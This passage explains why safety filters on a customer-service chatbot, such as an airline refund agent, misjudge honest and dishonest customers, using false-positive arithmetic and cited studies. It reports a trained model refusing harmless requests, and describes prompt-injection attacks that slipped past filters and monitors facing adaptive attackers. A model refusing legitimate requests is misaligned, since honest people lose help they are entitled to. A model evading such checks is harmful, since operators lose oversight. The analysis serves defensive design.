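Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues repeated their training without the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model's average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but its score on harmless requests that looked forbidden fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent. Those requests concerned things like passwords rather than off-topic questions, but a model trained to keep to one subject could similarly learn to refuse legitimate questions that sound off-topic if its training included too few of them.

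Limiting the subjects a chatbot will discuss can reduce what a company spends on people using it for free computing. It does little to stop dishonest refund requests, because an airline's support bot should discuss refunds.

### Polite requests for undeserved refunds

Developers train many filters to detect harmful content by giving them examples labelled harmful or harmless. The filters learn which features of the text go with each label. For example, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 restrict its use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A polite message about a cancelled holiday has none of the features that these filters would learn to block.

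Training the filter on refund fraud would help only partly. Suppose two passengers, one honest and one lying, send the same message: "I had insurance and fell ill, so please refund my ticket." A filter that reads only the message must give both the same score, so it blocks both or neither. More training can't change this, because telling the two apart requires checking the booking record and whether the passenger was really ill.

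Some dishonest messages contain clues, such as a claim that contradicts something the customer said earlier. A filter that reads the entire conversation could detect these clues. If it also reads the booking record, it can catch a false claim about insurance, as ordinary code can. A false claim of illness would still get through unless the conversation or the paperwork showed it was false.

Nasr and colleagues found a similar problem with prompt injection. Many of the attacks that got past the filters were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to replace the user's instructions, so the filters could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

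Adding more checks can also reduce a model's general ability. Guo and colleagues tried several on their trained model, including the output monitor and repeating the operator's rule after the user's message. Against fixed attacks, some checks made the model slightly safer but reduced its general ability by more, and others made both worse. The monitor was more useful against attackers who adapted, so a test with only fixed attacks would have understated its value.

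### Two honest customers for every attacker

Even an accurate filter can stop more honest customers than attackers, because most customers are honest. If 10,000 people contact an airline and 1 percent of them are attackers, a filter that catches 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly stops 2 percent of everyone else will stop 95 attackers and 198 honest customers.

| | Attackers | Honest customers |
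|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Stopped | 95 | 198 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,702 |

The filter stops about two honest customers for every attacker it catches, so the airline shouldn't close an account or refuse a claim merely because the filter stopped someone. It could instead ask another question or pass the conversation to a person.

The ratio gets worse as attackers become rarer. With one attacker in every 1,000 customers, the same filter stops about 21 honest people for each attacker it catches. The number of honest people stopped also depends on whether the 2 percent applies to each customer or to each message. If the filter checks every message and its errors are independent, an honest customer who sends eight messages has a 15 percent chance of being stopped at least once.

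Whether the filter is worth its cost depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed without it. Having employees review all 293 stopped conversations costs $2,930, at $10 each. If each of the 95 attackers had a 5 percent chance of obtaining a $200 refund, the filter prevents an expected loss of only $950. If they had a 60 percent chance, it prevents $11,400. Many attacks would fail anyway. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2 percent of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions succeeded, though the competitions did not involve refunds.

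A filter trained to recognise attackers' tactics could learn to block the people with the most urgent problems. A stranded passenger, for example, may sound as insistent and distressed as the simulated attackers in the tests by Nakash and colleagues.

The airline could reduce these errors by running the filter only when the agent is about to pay a refund. Suppose all 100 attackers reach that point, along with 500 honest passengers, and the filter is as accurate as before. It would still catch 95 attackers but stop only 10 honest passengers. All 10 might be entitled to refunds, so the airline would still need an employee to review their claims.
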